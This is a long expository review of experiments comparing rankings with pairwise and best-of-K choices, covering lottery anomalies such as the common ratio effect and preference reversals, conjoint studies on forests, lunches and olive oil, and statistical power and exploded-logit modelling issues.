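Psychologists have compared ranking with pairwise comparison for more than a century, partly because ranking takes much less work. Comparing 20 items in every possible pair takes 190 judgements, and Louis Thurstone, in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, called this one of the most laborious experimental methods. Ranking the same items, which psychologists then called the order of merit method, takes one sorting of 20 cards.

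In *The Order of Merit Method and the Method of Paired Comparisons*, Mabel Barrett summarised an experiment she published in 1914. People judged how heavy some weights were, how good some handwriting was, and how strongly they believed various statements. Some groups ranked the items first and compared them in pairs a month later, while others did the reverse. The correlation between the group orders from the two methods averaged 0.987 across the three kinds of material. For comparison, swapping two neighbours in a list of ten lowers the correlation with the original order from 1 to 0.988.

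We learn less about individuals from these figures. People whose judgements of handwriting and beliefs were close to the group's in one format tended to be close in the other too (a correlation of 0.72). For weights the correlation was only 0.01, because people differed so little in their pairwise judgements that who was closer to the group was mostly chance. Neither correlation measures how often people's rankings contradicted their own pairwise answers.

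Barrett found ranking and paired comparison equally good for studying judgement, and preferred ranking because it took less time and labour. *Some Characteristics of Judgments of Evaluation* soon cited her as having demonstrated the superiority of ranking, a broader claim than she had made.

Kate Hevner's *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930) compared the distances between items as well as their order. In her study, 370 students ranked 20 handwriting samples of the phrase "A very good explanation" and also compared them in all 190 pairs. Hevner told the students to judge neatness and the uniformity of the slant and letter shapes. She then split each ranking into all its pairs and fitted Thurstone's model with normal noise to both sets of data, so any difference between them could not have come from the method of analysis.

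When Hevner plotted one set of utilities against the other, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.18. The gaps between samples were therefore in nearly the same proportions in both formats, but about 18% larger in one. This means the formats differed a little in scale and hardly at all in preference. The students also sorted the samples into eleven piles from best to worst, and the values from the piles had a curved relation to those from both rankings and pairs. So not all methods match as closely as rankings and pairs did.

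The study favoured agreement in some ways. The instructions listed the ranking task before the pairs, so many students had probably ranked the 20 samples before they compared them in pairs. Hevner also picked samples that ranged from very good to very bad, and told all the students what to look for. They did not need to decide how much untidiness they would accept in return for, say, a more attractive style.

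### Ranking lotteries on strips of card

A lottery forces people to make that kind of trade-off. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* reports three experiments that compare rankings of lotteries with pairwise choices by the same people. The paper is anonymous and undated, but it cites nothing later than 2002, and the University of Warwick's *Working papers* page credits it to Graham Loomes with Ian Bateman, Brett Day and Robert Sugden. The same four economists used the first two experiments in a companion paper, *Can ranking techniques elicit robust values?* (Bateman, Day and colleagues, 2006), which adds that the participants were students at the University of East Anglia.

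In the first experiment, each lottery offered one prize or nothing, for example a 0.75 chance of £15. The researchers drew each lottery as columns on a strip of card, with each column's width showing the chance of one outcome. Participants made 12 pairwise choices and did two ranking tasks, each time putting 20 strips in order without ties. Ten strips showed lotteries and ten showed sure amounts between £2 and £12. The results cover about 154 people. The second experiment had about 150 participants and 25 strips in each ranking, and the third had 100 participants and 20 strips.

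Participants played for real money, and the researchers tried to give them the same incentive in both formats. At the end, a random draw picked one task. If it picked the choices, the researchers drew one of the 12 pairs and the participant played the lottery she had chosen. If it picked a ranking, they drew two of the 20 strips and she played whichever she had ranked higher. In both cases, she did best by following her true preferences.

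The incentives did not match exactly, though. Twenty strips make 190 pairs, so any one pair was about 16 times less likely to determine the payment in a ranking task than in the choice task. Participants therefore had less reason to compare each pair carefully when ranking.

### The common ratio effect

The researchers wanted to know whether a famous anomaly in pairwise choice would also appear in rankings. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, holds that people value a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If we set the utility of winning nothing to zero, a person prefers £9 for sure to a 0.75 chance of £15 when:

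u(£9) > 0.75 × u(£15)

Now divide both chances of winning by five. The choice is between a 0.20 chance of £9 and a 0.15 chance of £15, and the person prefers the first when:

0.20 × u(£9) > 0.15 × u(£15)

This is the same inequality with both sides multiplied by 0.20, so anyone who takes the sure £9 should also take the 0.20 chance of £9. But many people take the sure £9 and then switch to the 0.15 chance of £15, a pattern called the common ratio effect. Some people make the opposite switch, but usually far fewer.

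The table shows how the 153 participants who answered all the relevant questions divided.

| Preferences in the two pairs | Choice | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| £9 for sure; 0.20 chance of £9 | 13 | 32 |
| £9 for sure; 0.15 chance of £15 | 55 | 29 |
| 0.75 chance of £15; 0.20 chance of £9 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 chance of £15; 0.15 chance of £15 | 75 | 65 |

The two middle rows contain the people who violated the theory. They split 55 to 10 in pairwise choices, which is the usual common ratio effect, but 29 to 27 in rankings, as we would expect if people switched at random.

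But ranking only reduced the number of violations from 65 to 56. Across the experiment's four such cases, there were 235 violations in choice and 226 in ranking, and the split between the two types of violation changed from 186 against 49 to 108 against 118. So the group as a whole seemed to follow expected utility theory when it ranked, but individuals contradicted the theory nearly as often as when they chose.

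This result was weaker in the later experiments. The second experiment had three cases, all with a strong common ratio effect in choice. Ranking reduced the imbalance in all three, but it remained statistically significant in one. The third experiment included six cases in which the smaller chances of winning differed by only 0.05, and all six showed the effect in choice. In the rankings, three still showed it, two showed no significant imbalance, and one showed a significant imbalance in the opposite direction.

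### Could the rankings simply be noisier?

Many of the differences between the formats look like the effect of noisier answers, which pull a majority towards an even split. The table gives the share of people who preferred the safer option in six of the pairs. The first three pairs come from the first experiment, the fourth from the second, and the last two from the third.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer | Ranked the safer higher |
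|---|---|---|---|
| £9 for sure | 0.75 chance of £15 | 44% | 40% |
| 0.20 chance of £9 | 0.15 chance of £15 | 15% | 39% |
| £6 for sure | 0.80 chance of £9 | 52% | 27% |
| 0.15 chance of £25 | 0.10 chance of £35 | 48% | 65% |
| 0.25 chance of £10 | 0.20 chance of £15 | 39% | 58% |
| 0.15 chance of £25 and 0.75 of £10 | 0.30 chance of £25 and 0.50 of £10 | 37% | 59% |

The common ratio effect disappeared in the example above because of the change in the second row, where the safer option's share rose from 15% in choices to 39% in rankings. Noise could in principle explain that rise. To see how much noise this would take, suppose everyone has a true preference and makes independent mistakes, at rate e in choices and rate f in rankings. Each observed share's distance from 50% is then proportional to 1 − 2e for choices and 1 − 2f for rankings. The distances are 35.0 and 11.4 percentage points,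 so 1 − 2e must be 3.06 times 1 − 2f. People's choices and rankings disagreed on this pair 34% of the time, which gives an agreement score of 0.32 (1 − 2 × 0.34), and this must equal the product of the two factors. The factors are therefore 0.99 for choices and 0.32 for rankings.

If noise explained all of the movement, people would have to make mistakes in about 34% of rankings but only 0.5% of choices. For comparison, Carbone and Hey's participants seemed to make mistakes in about 6% of their choices between lotteries. The rates are similar for two of the other three pairs with small chances, at least 31% for rankings and at most 1.4% for choices. For the fourth pair, they are more believable, at 28% and 9%. Noise in the rankings may well explain part of the movement, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

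The lower rows are even harder to explain as noise, because errors that are equally common on both sides cannot turn a minority into a majority. In the pair from the second experiment, 53 of 111 people chose the safer lottery, but 72 ranked it higher. In the last row, 37 of 100 people chose the safer lottery and 59 ranked it higher.

Preferences shifted the other way when people compared £6 for sure with a 0.80 chance of £9. A slight majority chose the sure £6 when the two options were paired, but nearly three quarters ranked the lottery above it. 54 people chose the sure amount but ranked the lottery higher, while 16 did the reverse. The three experiments contain 70 comparisons of this kind, so a few will look impressive by chance, but a split as uneven as 54 to 16 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The researchers suggest that certainty is especially attractive when it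 is one of only two options, and that ranking weakens this attraction.

Nobody in these experiments answered the same pairwise question twice, so we can't rule out that a reversal on any single pair happened because one group made many more mistakes than the other.

Formats other than ranking also change how cautious people appear to be. In *Context matters*, Zhou and Hey (2017) measured the risk aversion of 96 people by four methods, including pairwise choices and stated values but not ranking. The estimates depended more on the method than on the theory of choice assumed.

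### Similar probabilities and circular choices

The researchers explain much of the difference with an idea from the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Jonathan Leland. When two lotteries differ greatly in one respect and only slightly in another, people tend to ignore the slight difference. A 0.20 chance of £9 seems about as likely as a 0.15 chance of £15, so people choose the larger prize. When the choice is between a certain prize and a 0.75 chance of a larger one, neither difference looks small, and many people choose the certain prize.

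This account predicts that the common ratio effect will be strongest when the smaller chances are closest together. In the first experiment, an average of 79% of those who had chosen the safer option in the original pair switched when the smaller chances differed by 0.05, compared with 64% when they differed by 0.10. In the second experiment, the figures were 84% and 57%. When the difference was 0.15, in the third experiment, the effect was absent, and choices and rankings gave much the same pattern.

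The account also predicts circular choices. Take these three lotteries:

- a 0.25 chance of £6
- a 0.20 chance of £9
- a 0.15 chance of £15

Someone who ignores differences of 0.05 in the chance of winning will choose £9 over £6 and £15 over £9. But the chances of winning £6 and £15 differ by 0.10. If she notices that, she may choose the safer £6, and her choices then form a circle. Amos Tversky reported circles like this in 1969, but in only eight people, whom he had picked from 18 because they already showed the tendency.

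In the first experiment, 17 of 159 people made this circle and 5 made the reverse one. The second experiment included all six pairs of four lotteries, and the four lotteries form four sets of three. In each set, 18 to 20 people made the predicted circle and 1 to 4 made the reverse one. The researchers assumed that noise would make the two directions equally common, so they took the imbalance as evidence for the similarity account.

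That assumption is doubtful. In the first experiment, 80% of people chose £9 over £6, 85% chose £15 over £9 and 25% chose £6 over £15. If everyone had answered each question at random with these probabilities, 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 17% would have made the predicted circle and only about 2% the reverse, or 27 people against 4. That is an even greater imbalance than the actual one. For the second experiment, the same calculation gives imbalances of between roughly 2.5 and 6.5 to one, while the actual ones were between 5 and 20 to one. So the second experiment somewhat supports the similarity account, but less than the raw counts suggest.

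The majority for £15 over £6 was the smallest of the three, at 75%. If everyone had the same utilities and the same amount of noise, it should have been the largest, because the gap between those two options spans the other two gaps. We would expect this result if people pay more attention to the chances when the chances differ more, but a mixture of people with different tastes could also produce it.

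### Does ranking work by forcing people to be consistent?

Someone who chooses lottery A over B, B over C, and C over A has to reverse at least one of those choices when she ranks all three. The researchers offer this as a reason why ranking changes people's answers.

There were too few of those people to explain the results. When the options were a 0.25 chance of £6 and a 0.15 chance of £15, 36 people chose the £15 lottery but ranked the £6 one higher, while 12 did the opposite. The people who made the predicted circle had chosen the £6 lottery in this pair, so none of them can be among the 36. Only five people made the reverse circle. At least 31 of the 36 therefore changed their answer even though their pairwise choices among these three lotteries did not form a circle.

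The same applies across all three pairs, where people moved from the riskier option to the safer one 115 times. The 17 people who made the predicted circle could have moved at most twice each, and the five who made the reverse circle at most once each, so these two groups made at most 39 of the moves. At least 76 came from people whose choices already fitted an order.

The researchers also suggest that ranking encourages people to judge each lottery as a whole. When participants see strips showing chances from 0.10 to certainty and a wide range of prizes, they may find it less natural to ignore a small difference between two lotteries. This could also affect people with consistent choices, but the experiments don't test it separately.

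### A violation that ranking did not remove

If ranking helped people to follow expected utility theory, it should also reduce other violations of the theory. The third experiment tested this with mixtures of lotteries. For example, lottery F offers a 0.30 chance of £20, a 0.50 chance of £10 and otherwise nothing. If a coin toss decides whether a person receives £10 for sure or plays F, she has a 0.15 chance of £20 and a 0.75 chance of £10 overall, which is the same as lottery G, also in the experiment.

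Under expected utility theory, the value of the mixture G lies halfway between the values of £10 and F. Anyone who prefers one of these to the other should therefore rank G second of the three. Economists call this property betweenness.

Excluding the nine people whose choices formed a circle, 20 put G first in their pairwise choices and 18 put it last. In the rankings, 25 put it first and 8 last, so ranking made the violations much more one-sided.

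The experiment included six sets of three like this one. Across all six, people's choices put the mixture first 167 times and last 72 times, and their rankings put it first 176 times and last 53 times. The imbalance was statistically significant in all six sets for rankings and in four for choices.

This result counts against two simple accounts of the common ratio experiments. If ranking made people follow expected utility theory, they should have ranked the mixture in the middle much more often. If ranking only added noise, the imbalance should have shrunk. The result also limits what the similarity account can explain, since ignoring small differences does not by itself lead a person with consistent choices to rank the mixture first.

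The researchers conclude that pairwise choices between lotteries may be more vulnerable to bias than rankings, although economists had tended to blame rankings when the two disagreed. Their evidence supports this conclusion for lotteries with similar chances. But rankings have their own bias, so they are not a neutral standard.

### The other strips on the table

Participants saw only two options in the pairwise task, but saw the same two among 18 or 23 others in the ranking task. The experiments therefore changed both the question and the surrounding options. A researcher could separate the effects of these changes by leaving all the strips on the table while people choose between two of them.

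In the second experiment, the other options in a set may have affected how people ranked the same two lotteries. One set included long shots, such as a 0.15 chance of £50. Another replaced these with lotteries that were likely to pay out, such as a 0.90 chance of £18. In the set with long shots, 65% of people ranked a 0.15 chance of £25 above a 0.10 chance of £35, compared with 51% in the other set. The difference was reversed for another pair: 49% ranked a 0.25 chance of £12 above a 0.20 chance of £15 in the set with long shots, compared with 60% in the other set. When people chose between these lotteries in pairs, between 43% and 49% of each group chose the safer one.

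For the first pair, ranking made people more cautious only among the long shots, and for the second pair only among the likely winners. These differences are not much larger than chance could produce, and we picked them from a long list. But a researcher who had used only one set of strips might have reached a different conclusion about how ranking affects each pair.

The other lotteries in the set had a far larger effect on the money value that people gave a lottery. Because the strips included sure amounts, Bateman and colleagues could infer a value from each ranking. If someone ranked a lottery between £6 and £7, its inferred value was £6.50. In the first experiment, both ranking tasks included a 0.40 chance of £18, which pays £7.20 on average. Its average inferred value was £5.80 when most of the other lotteries were attractive and £8.64 when most were poor. Of 154 people, 121 valued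 it more highly among the poor lotteries and 17 valued it less.

The procedure probably exaggerated this effect. Participants first put the ten lotteries in order, then added the sure amounts. The 0.40 chance of £18 ranked, on average, between second and third among the poor lotteries and between eighth and ninth among the attractive ones. Anyone who spread the sure amounts fairly evenly through the list would have placed high amounts near the top lotteries and low amounts near the bottom ones, whatever the lotteries were. In the second experiment, participants sorted the lotteries and sure amounts together, and the largest effect fell from between 36% and 40% of the lottery's average value to less than 18%.

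### Preference reversals

Bateman and colleagues inferred these values to study another well-known anomaly, which psychologists first reported in 1971. People choose between a likely win, such as a 0.70 chance of £12, and a long shot, such as a 0.10 chance of £60. They also state the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many choose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot, and few do the opposite. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the prizes when they set a price and give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

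If the price question causes the problem, values inferred from a ranking should agree better with people's choices. Bateman and colleagues had participants rank the likely wins in one set and the long shots in another. The sets had to be separate because, within a single ranking, a lottery placed higher automatically has a value at least as high as one placed lower.

The table gives the number of people in the first experiment who chose the likely win but valued the long shot more, followed by the number who did the opposite. Each result is based on between 116 and 151 people.

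| Likely win | Long shot | Stated prices | Values from rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 chance of £12 | 0.10 chance of £60 | 42 to 6 | 28 to 8 |
| 0.85 chance of £10 | 0.15 chance of £45 | 35 to 4 | 16 to 12 |
| 0.90 chance of £9 | 0.20 chance of £35 | 26 to 10 | 22 to 12 |
| 0.95 chance of £8 | 0.30 chance of £25 | 36 to 6 | 31 to 2 |

Overall, the usual reversal fell from 26% of cases to 17%, but the size of the fall varied widely between rows. How each lottery compared with others of its type helps to explain why. Reversals hardly declined in the last row, where the long shot was the favourite among the long shots but the likely win was only third among the likely wins. Most of the imbalance disappeared in the second row, where the likely win was the favourite of its type and the long shot was only third.

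The second experiment tried to remove this distortion by surrounding the likely wins and the long shots with the same other lotteries. The usual reversal then occurred in just under 10% of cases, and its opposite in about 6%. Bateman and colleagues compare the first figure with an average of 28% in a then unfinished review of earlier studies. In one combination of sets, the two kinds of reversal were almost equally common, at 47 and 44, but those sets did not have the same surrounding lotteries.

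Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers counted consistent choices. The sure amounts in the second experiment were £1 apart, and anyone who placed both lotteries between the same two amounts counted as consistent, whichever lottery they had chosen. Participants did not state prices in that experiment, so the comparison with 28% is between different people and different lotteries.

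Oliver (2006), in *Further evidence of preference reversals*, found a similar result for health. The study used distributions of life expectancy instead of money, and compared people's choices with their direct valuations and with values inferred from their rankings. Reversals were fewer and less one-sided with the values inferred from rankings. Oliver recommends repeating the test with more realistic descriptions of health before deciding which method best reveals preferences.

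## Does a single best-of-K choice match first place in a full ranking?

When people are shown three or four options, researchers have found little or no difference between the option they choose and the one they rank first. In the one experiment that also used sets of eight, choices and first-place rankings diverged for those larger sets.

In the lottery experiments, people saw more options when they ranked than when they chose. In a cleaner test, everyone sees the same set. For example, one group of diners sees curry, pasta, salad and soup and names the best. Another group ranks the same four dishes, and the researcher keeps only the first place. Economists call this a recoded ranking.

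After each ranking is recoded as its first choice, every answer in both groups is one of four names. The researcher can compare the shares directly or fit the same model to both groups. If that model is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for both. The recoded rankings have no lower places, so the winner can't depend on how a method weights them. The test doesn't need Luce's axiom, because each name has the same expected share in both groups if their answers come from the same distribution of rankings, whatever that distribution is.

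So a gap too large to be chance must come from how ranking affects people's answers, but only if the researcher assigns people to the groups at random and gives both groups the same sets and the same reasons to answer carefully. Several published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions.

### Forests in Maine and Spain

Most of these studies use conjoint analysis, in which people judge products or policies described by a few features, and the researcher estimates how much they value each feature. In *A Comparison of Conjoint Analysis Response Formats*, a study of deforestation in Maine, Boyle, Holmes and colleagues (2001) asked separate groups for ratings, rankings or best-of-K choices. They converted ratings into rankings and top choices, and rankings into top choices, then checked whether the converted answers gave the same models and money values as answers given directly in those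 formats. They could not establish that the formats agreed. They also found that the option to refuse everything on offer affected some of the estimates.

One explanation is that people think differently when they rank. But a later poster, *Are Results from Non-Hypothetical Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis ... Similar?* (Akaichi, Nayga and Gil, 2012), attributes some of the differences in earlier studies to the use of different statistical techniques and experimental designs for the two formats.

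Caparrós, Oviedo and Campos (2008) tried to avoid such faults in *Would You Choose Your Preferred Option?*. They asked people about a programme to replant cork oaks in southern Spain, and concluded that the models and money values from the two formats were statistically indistinguishable.

*AJAE appendix for 'Would you choose your preferred option?'* (Caparrós, Oviedo and Campos, 2007) gives the details. Its counts imply about 450 people in each group. Each person answered eight sets of three options and paid nothing. One option appeared in every set, and the other 16 appeared once per person.

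Across the sixteen, an option's share of choices differed from its share of first places by 2.8 percentage points on average. Two groups of 450 answering in the *same* format would differ by about 2.5 points, so almost all of this could be chance. The largest gap was 24% against 30%. By our calculation that one gap is significant at the 5% level, but one such result in seventeen comparisons is about what chance would produce. (The appendix reports two significant results, and one of them is for the option that appeared in every set, with shares of 3.39% and 3.64%. A gap that small is easily due to chance.)

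The money values agree less well. When Caparrós and colleagues added respondents' income, age and other characteristics to the model, they still found no significant difference in preferences (a test statistic of 23.3, against a threshold of 27.6). Most of the money values did not differ significantly either. But the minimum estimate of the programme's overall value was 21.9 from choices and 38.0 from rankings, a significant difference in two of their three tests (p = 0.011 and p = 0.004). The maximum estimate was 184 from choices and 246 from rankings.

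The researcher calculates both values by dividing by the cost coefficient, which measures how strongly people react to cost. This coefficient was about a quarter smaller in the ranking group, which pushes up every money value. A test of all the coefficients together can easily miss a change in one of them. The study is therefore good evidence that the two methods agree on first places, but its evidence on money values is mixed.

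The test was also easy. Only 3 or 4% of answers put the recurring option first. If most people also ranked it last, ranking the set amounted to choosing between the other two, so we would expect the formats to match. The two groups found answering about equally difficult, with average ratings of 2.10 for choosing and 2.07 for ranking on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Buying lunch from a set of four or eight

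People lose nothing by answering a survey about forests carelessly. In *Are Results from Non‐hypothetical Choice‐based Conjoint Analyses ... Similar?*, Akaichi, Nayga and Gil (2013) therefore made people buy what they chose. They also varied the number of options.

The products were combinations of a sandwich and a drink, priced between €3.35 and €4.75. The 2012 poster, which covers the small sets, reports that 86 students were randomly divided between the two formats and each saw 16 sets. Each set had three combinations and the option of buying nothing. Students in the choice format picked one of these four options. Those in the ranking format ranked the three combinations or said they wanted none.

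In *A comparison of alternative conjoint analysis formats in non-hypothetical settings*, Gil and Akaichi used sets of two sizes, the larger with seven combinations and the option of buying nothing. Students received €10, and a random draw determined which set counted. Those who had made a single choice bought the combination they had chosen, and those who had ranked the set bought the one they had ranked first. This is a good design for comparing first places because students had the same incentive to get the first place right in both formats, although rankers lost nothing by filling in the lower places carelessly.

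Students made one more choice, from a new set of nine options. The researchers left this choice out of the estimation and used each student's earlier answers to predict it.

In small sets, the two formats gave similar feature utilities, willingness to pay and prediction accuracy. In large sets, the utilities and prediction accuracy differed, but willingness to pay did not. Akaichi and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the two formats interchangeably only when the sets are small.

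Students who ranked seven lunch combinations may have had the same tastes as those who chose, but answered more or less noisily. That would change the scale of the utilities but not willingness to pay, which matches the published pattern. The difference in utilities therefore doesn't show that students wanted different lunches when they ranked seven of them.

The comparison of utilities may also produce false positives. Gil and Akaichi estimated each student's utilities with a method that pulls them towards the group average, then compared the groups with t-tests. T-tests require independent values, and this method makes the students' values dependent, so a chance difference between groups can look significant. However, the same tests found no general difference in the small sets.

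### Predicting which olive oil people buy

*Are ranking preferences information methods comparable with the choice experiment information* (Yangui, Akaichi and colleagues, 2014) tested which format better predicts a real purchase. The study split 220 people in Barcelona into four groups of 55, including one that chose and one that ranked, both with real money at stake. Each set had five one-litre bottles of olive oil, which differed in type, origin, brand and price, plus the option of buying nothing. People answered nine different sets, then repeated one of them. Finally, they chose one of ten bottles in a new set or bought nothing.

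| | Best choice | First place in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when the set was repeated | 78% | 76% |
| Final choice predicted correctly | 44% | 38% |
| Value placed on extra virgin oil | €0.76 | €1.14 |
| Value placed on Catalan origin | €0.75 | €0.79 |
| Value placed on origin elsewhere in Spain (outside Andalusia) | −€0.48 | −€0.96 |

Rankers repeated their first places as consistently as choosers repeated their choices, so rankers do not seem to have been much more careless about first place. Choosers' answers correctly predicted 24 of 55 final choices and rankers' answers predicted 21 of 55, a difference of three people. Real money made more difference than the format did. A third group chose without having to buy, and their answers predicted only 13 of 55 final choices.

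However, the incentives for choosing and ranking differed. When one of the main sets counted, a chooser bought the bottle she had chosen. A ranker bought her first-placed bottle with probability 34%, and her second, third, fourth and fifth with probabilities of 26%, 20%, 14% and 6%. This gave her a reason to rank all the bottles carefully, but less reason than a chooser had to get first place right. A ranker who swapped her two favourites lost on average only 8% of the difference in value between them, whereas a chooser who picked her second favourite lost the full difference.

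The utilities from choices, recoded rankings and a recoded best-worst task were not all the same (p < 0.005). Yangui and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because none of the money values differed significantly between formats. But with 55 people in a group, the money values are not precise enough to reveal a difference if there is one.

### How large a difference could these studies have missed?

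The published confidence intervals for the value of extra virgin oil run from €0.38 to €1.14 for choosers and from €0.51 to €1.76 for rankers. With estimates this imprecise, the true values would have to be about €1.05 apart for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference (80% power). That gap is larger than the estimated amount choosers would pay for extra virgin oil.

The comparison of predictions is no more sensitive. With 55 people in each group, the true success rates would have to differ by about 26 percentage points for the study to have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference. To detect a real fall from 44% to 38%, the researchers would have needed nearly 1,300 people in each group.

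*Comparing Results of Ranking Conjoint Analyses, Best Worst Scaling*, a fuller manuscript on the same experiment, estimates willingness to pay in another way and gets €0.98 for extra virgin oil from choices and €1.95 from recoded rankings. The second estimate is twice the first, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the manuscript counts the two as agreeing. It also finds 6 significant differences in 18 comparisons of feature utilities across choices, recoded rankings and recoded best-worst answers. It describes these differences as few, but chance alone would produce about one.

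The published tests of money values also leave out the value of buying a bottle rather than nothing. We can estimate this by dividing the utility of buying nothing by the coefficient for price. On the 2014 figures, a bottle with average features is worth about €2.75 to choosers and €7.25 to rankers. These estimates are rough because people varied widely in how much they cared about price, but the gap is about three times its standard error. Rankers had more reason to refuse a set, since they might have to buy their least favourite bottle, yet the estimates imply that they were more willing to buy.

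Choosers and rankers may not have answered the same question, because choosers could pick "none of them" as one more option in the set, whereas rankers could give it only instead of ranking the products. Boyle and colleagues had already found that the option to refuse can affect the estimates. A cleaner design would have people rank "none" alongside the products.

The cork oak study had more than eight times as many people per group, so its finding of no difference in first places is stronger evidence. Even so, for an option chosen about half the time, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was at least nine percentage points.

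### Top choices and rankings of facts

*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) provides a much larger public source of both kinds of answer, with 12,384 answers from 1,152 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some questions asked for the top option and others for a full ranking, and most also asked people to predict what others would say. Each worker answered in two randomly chosen formats. Of the workers, 720 saw sets of four options and 432 saw sets of five.

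We can compare top choices with first places in full rankings in this data set, because workers gave only a top choice in one format and only a full ranking in another, with no prediction in either. If Hosseini and colleagues spread the formats evenly, each of these two has about 1,200 answers for sets of four. That is enough to detect a gap of about six percentage points in how often workers put the correct option first, or a slightly larger gap after accounting for each worker giving five answers per format.

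The paper does not report this comparison. It scores a top choice as right or wrong and a ranking by Kendall's tau, so the two scores are not directly comparable. A worker who guesses at random among four options averages 25% accuracy on top choices and a tau of zero on rankings.

It does report how well each format recovers the true order from pooled votes. With four options and a Borda-based scoring rule, the pooled order has a tau of 0.14 with the true order in both formats that ask for rankings, and 0.17 and 0.20 in two that ask for top choices. With five options, the figures are 0.07 and 0.10 for rankings, and 0.10 and 0.05 for top choices. Asking for the lower places didn't clearly improve the results. But we can't tell from these figures whether first places match, because two sets of votes can be equally far from the true order and still put different options first.

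The questions also limit what we can learn about preferences from the first places. Workers judged which country has the most people, which film earned the most and which painting sold for the highest price. These questions have correct answers, so a difference between formats would show that people are more accurate in one of them, perhaps because they think harder, not that they like different things. The sets had only four or five options, so we can't tell from this data what happens with eight.

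### Is it the size of the set?

The studies of recoded rankings differ in many ways, but the results line up fairly well with the number of options.

| Study | Options in a set | People per group | Real purchase | Do first places match choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caparrós and colleagues | 3 | about 450 | no | yes, though some money values differ |
| Akaichi and colleagues, small sets | 4 | about 43 | yes | no general difference found |
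| Yangui and colleagues | 6 | 55 | yes | utilities differ in part; feature values not significantly |
| Akaichi and colleagues, large sets | 8 | roughly 50 | yes | utilities and predictions differ; willingness to pay does not |

The obvious alternative explanations fit the evidence less well. Using real money doesn't determine whether best-of-K choices match first places in rankings, because Akaichi and colleagues found both matches and mismatches with real purchases. The kind of good doesn't determine it either, because Boyle and colleagues and Caparrós and colleagues both studied forests and reached opposite conclusions.

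Set size may also affect whether the two formats agree. Three combinations can be ranked in 6 ways and seven in 5,040, so the number of possible answers grows much faster for ranking than for choosing. The order in which people fill in the ranking could matter as well. In the earlier example, one option has strength 9 and the rest have strength 1. Among three lunches, the strong one comes first with probability 0.82 if people pick the best and 0.85 if they rank from the bottom up. Among seven, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.77. If rankers worked from the bottom up, the formats would nearly match in small sets and clearly differ in large ones, even though the strengths stayed the same. None of these studies recorded the order in which people filled in their rankings.

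Some evidence suggests that larger sets need not change estimated preferences. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) ran two pre-registered experiments on political candidates and government budgets. In one, people chose between two profiles or ranked three. In the other, the number of profiles was two, four or six. The estimated effects of each feature were similar throughout. But Robinson and colleagues split the rankings into all their pairs instead of keeping only first places, and they averaged over randomly varied rival profiles, which could hide a change in which profile comes first.

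Set size is therefore the best available guide to when the formats agree, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one experiment on students' preferences among sandwiches, with about 50 people in each group. Finding a significant difference at eight options and none at four is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap at four may have been too small to detect with 86 students. A proper test would compare the two gaps directly. Even detecting a five-point gap in the share of a popular option would require nearly 1,600 independent answers in each format at each set size, far more than the number of people in any of the purchase experiments.

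## Do lower places in a ranking express the same preferences as first place?

Utilities estimated from the lower places in rankings often differ from those estimated from first place. A wrong model can produce such a difference even if each person ranks consistently. But the question also affects people's second choices, since asking for the worst option gives different results from asking for the second best.

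### Turning one ranking into several choices

The manual for the statistics program Stata lists "exploded logit" as another name for the Plackett-Luce model. Economists use this name because the model explodes one ranking into several choices, one for each stage.

In most surveys the options are combinations of features, and an option's utility is a weighted sum of them. The exploded logit uses the same weights at every stage. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, explain that if the model is correct, discarding the lower places reduces precision but still gives the right weights in large samples. We can therefore test the model by fitting each stage separately and comparing the weights.

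Suppose 1,000 people rank A, B and C, and 500 put A first, 300 B and 200 C. These first choices fit strengths of 5, 3 and 2. The table shows how their second choices might turn out. In the middle column, the utility gaps are half as large for the second choice as for the first. In the last column, B and C swap strengths for the second choice.

| Second choice | Same utilities | Same preferences, more noise | Different preferences |
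|---|---|---|---|
| B over C, of the 500 who put A first | 300 | 275 | 200 |
| A over C, of the 300 who put B first | 214 | 184 | 188 |
| A over B, of the 200 who put C first | 125 | 113 | 143 |

The researcher can tell these cases apart by applying the earlier scale test to the two stages instead of to two formats. The exploded logit is the version in which both stages share the same two utility gaps, with no multiplier.

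According to Yan and Yoo, Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin found in 1982 that the estimates can change significantly with the number of places the researcher includes. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied this problem in consumers' rankings and gave each stage of the ranking its own multiplier. They observed that estimates often shrink steadily as the researcher adds lower places, as we would expect if people are less certain about the options they like less.

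A 1991 transport study by Moshe Ben-Akiva, Takayuki Morikawa and Fumiaki Shiroishi found that the information in rankings was less stable at lower places, according to *For better or worse?* (Krucien, Sicsic and Ryan, 2019). The researchers tested a model that combined all the places and rejected it, even after allowing each place its own scale and correcting for bias in other ways. Many researchers went back to asking only for the best option.

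### How a wrong model can imitate careless ranking

Yan and Yoo doubt that these tests show anything about how carefully people rank. In one of their examples, options A, B and C have utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Each simulated person adds random noise to the three utilities once and ranks the options by the results, so her second place is exactly as reliable as her first. But the noise is normally distributed, whereas the exploded logit assumes Gumbel noise.

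Yan and Yoo give the probability of each of the six orders, which lets us calculate the utility gaps a researcher would estimate at each stage.

| Comparison | Gap from first choices | Gap from second choices |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| B over C | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| A over C | 2.33 | 1.55 |

Every gap shrinks by 33% to about 40%. A researcher would conclude that people had the same preferences at both stages but chose second place more carelessly. In a survey of ordinary size, a test that allowed scale to differ between the stages would almost never contradict this conclusion, because one multiplier fits all three gaps closely.

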